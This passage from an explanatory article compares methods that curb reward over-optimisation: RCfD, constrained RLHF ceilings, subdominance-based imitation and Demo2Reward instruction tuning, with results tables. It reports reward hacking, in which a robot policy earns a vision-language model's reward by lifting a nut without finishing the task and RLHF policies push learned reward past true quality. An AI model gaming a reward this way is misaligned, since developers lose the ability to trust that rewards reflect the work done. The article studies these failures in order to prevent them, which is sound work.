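|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Cloned policy | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximising the reward | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Maximising it with a KL weight of 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

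RCfD avoided the collapse in naturalness and did better than cloning. A well-chosen KL penalty did slightly better than RCfD, but Rita and colleagues had to train policies with several penalties to find it. RCfD's main advantage here was that it needed no such search.

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, plain maximisation reached a learned reward of 5.64, while RCfD's target held it to 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14. The judge found no sign that the higher reward had done harm. It rated 98 per cent of the maximising policy's summaries natural and 97 per cent of RCfD's, and called 99 per cent of each policy's summaries successful. These ratings were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have registered any further improvement, so it does not show whether the extra reward reflected better summaries.

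Both policies also scored higher than the demonstrations on success and naturalness, so an agent can match a learned reward and still do better in ways the reward does not measure. It can also have faults that the reward does not capture. Both policies wrote far longer summaries than people did, and RCfD matched the human length only when the researchers gave length its own reward and target.

### Ceilings on component rewards

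A developer who can measure true performance doesn't have to use the demonstrations' level as the target. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues introduced constrained RLHF, which tries to find the level at which each learned reward stops tracking quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes its own version of the method. The researchers first train agents on the learned reward without a KL penalty and plot their scores from a gold model. The proxy point is the learned reward at which the gold score peaks. They then train a new policy to reach this value and stay there.

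If there are several component rewards, each has its own proxy point. In simplified form, the new policy maximises

Σ μᵢ ( Jᵢ − θᵢ ) − KL( policy ‖ starting policy )

where Jᵢ is the policy's average for component i, θᵢ is its proxy point, and μᵢ is an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the component is below its proxy point and falls while it is above. The 2025 version keeps each weight between −1 and 1, so a negative weight can push an excessive reward back down. The original version used a smoother limit, which changed the weights so slowly that they stayed high for too long after the policy had reached its target.

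In the earlier example, the agent's true score rises from the expert's 100 to 150 and then falls to 120. If its learned reward is 40 at the peak, a ceiling of 40 could preserve the whole gain of 50, whereas a target at the expert's level would probably lose most of it. But a learned reward of 40 does not guarantee a true score of 150, because the new policy could earn the same reward in a different way. The peak may also move when developers change the policy's size, as it did in Raychev and colleagues' experiments.

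The main obstacle is the first step, which requires true scores for a whole training run. Rita and colleagues chose demonstrations as their target partly to avoid this requirement and the extra computation.

### Aiming to be acceptable on every feature

A single learned reward lets an agent make up for bad behaviour in one respect with very good behaviour in another. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this. Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough rather than searching for the best. Shah and colleagues treat each demonstration as behaviour that its demonstrator found acceptable and train an agent to be at least as good on every measured feature.

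Their training signal is the subdominance, a penalty that the agent tries to reduce to zero. If each feature f measures something undesirable, the subdominance relative to one demonstration is

Σ max( 0, α ( f(agent) − f(demonstration) ) + 1 )

where the sum runs over the features and α can differ between them. A feature stops contributing once the agent beats the demonstration by a margin of 1/α.

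Suppose a demonstrated lap took 60 seconds and included four collisions. Let α be 0.5 for time and 1 for collisions, which sets margins of two seconds and one collision. An agent that laps in 55 seconds with five collisions has a subdominance of 0 for time and 2 for collisions. Cutting the lap to 40 seconds would not lower the total. A lap of 57 seconds with three collisions would reduce it to zero. Shah and colleagues prove that an agent with zero subdominance is acceptable to the demonstrator if the demonstrator's costs never fall when any feature rises.

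With many demonstrations, the best ones keep influencing training after the agent has overtaken the rest. The agent may also beat two demonstrators by combining the speed of one's lap with the cleanness of the other's. Once it beats every demonstration by a margin on every feature, it has no incentive to improve further.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from an imperfect policy, and on human demonstrations of Lunar Lander. The table shows average true returns. The T-REX variant learned its reward from the same features as the new method.

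| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX variant | GAIL | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 116 | 199 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 195 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 2,657 | 601 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,535 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 90 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander (human) | 173 | −310 | −254 | 193 |

Only the new method beat the average demonstration every time. Its gains over the best demonstrations were small or absent. On HalfCheetah it scored 1,591 against the best demonstration's 1,483, but on Walker it did not beat the best demonstration, which scored 4,293. The drawback of its caution was clearest on Hopper, where the T-REX variant scored 81 per cent higher.

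Shah and colleagues also measured how often each agent was at least as good as a demonstration on every feature, relative to how often one demonstration was as good as another. The T-REX variant's figure was zero on all five tasks with artificial demonstrations, even where its return was high. The new method's figures ranged from 1.03 to 2.64. On CartPole, standard T-REX kept the pole upright but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had.

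The guarantee covers only what the features measure. In a variant that learned its own features, the Lunar Lander agent had the best acceptability figure on that task, 2.24, but an average true return of −269. The true return evidently included something the listed features did not measure.

### Correcting a reward model with demonstrations

Developers can also use demonstrations to find and fix errors in a reward model before training starts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots whose reward came from a vision-language model, a general model of images and text. After each attempt, the model classified a video of it as a success or a failure.

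In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The model often marked the task as complete once the robot had lifted the nut, so a policy that ended each attempt holding the nut could earn the same reward as one that finished. The learned reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

The remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction that the vision-language model receives and leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

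1. A person marks the frames in a few demonstrations where the task is complete.
2. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames, so most of them show an unfinished task.
3. The reward model judges every clip under the current instruction.
4. A second vision-language model sees some of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
5. The software keeps the new instruction if it scores better, then returns to step 3, for 100 rounds in all.

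The score is the share of unfinished clips judged correctly plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips judged correctly. The table shows results from three demonstrations of a robot moving a can. Its last row is a useless instruction that makes the model always report failure.

| Instruction | Unfinished clips judged successful | Finished clips judged successful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
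| Tuned | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |
| Always reports failure | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

The useless instruction scores far better than the original and almost as well as the tuned one. The search rarely recovered once it had found such an instruction, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the best result.

Missing almost a third of the successes did less damage than rewarding failures. If the misses are random, a policy that always succeeds still earns 0.69 on average, well above the zero for an unfinished attempt. Misses would do more harm if they were concentrated on one way of succeeding, because training would then steer the robot away from it, even if that way was better than the expert's.

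On four simulated tasks, tuning the instruction raised success rates by up to 40 per cent over the untuned model. On one of them, pushing a mug to a coffee machine, the robot did almost as well as it did with the true reward. After about 100 attempts, a physical robot learning to put a lid on a pot had a success rate 20 per cent higher than with the untuned model, and it matched a robot trained on a hand-written success test.

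This repair needs no simulator, unlike the re-rendering method that Luo and colleagues used to remove credit for opening the wrong drawer. But it can correct only errors that appear in the demonstrations. The clips show the right task at various stages of completion, so they would not reveal that a model also rewards opening the wrong drawer. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the tuned instruction may also fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the camera view changes. One of their instructions described a blue stick as red because the model tended to perceive it that way.

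### Which methods can exceed the expert

To compare the methods, suppose there is a genuine short cut that no demonstration contains.

| Method | Can the objective favour beating the expert? | Effect on the short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic ensemble | Yes | Rewards it if the models agree that it is good |
| Maxmin learning | Yes | Favours it if it improves the worst case |
| Random Expert Distillation | No | Gives it little reward, because it is unfamiliar |
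| RCfD | Not on the learned reward | Penalises it if it scores above the demonstration |
| Constrained RLHF | Yes, up to the ceiling | Rewards it until the learned reward reaches the ceiling |
| Subdominance | Yes, by a margin | Rewards the time saved up to the margin, but penalises any feature that gets worse |
| Tuned instruction | Yes | Rewards it if the model recognises the finish as a success |

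How much a developer loses by stopping at the expert's level depends on how good the expert is. The driver in Wang and colleagues' test completed the whole track, so an agent that matched the driver lost nothing that the test measured. But an agent that only matched the best of Brown and colleagues' stage 1 HalfCheetah demonstrations would fall 94 per cent short of the achievable distance. An agent trained with T-REX on the same demonstrations ran much further, but its training had to rely on the learned reward for behaviour that nobody had demonstrated.
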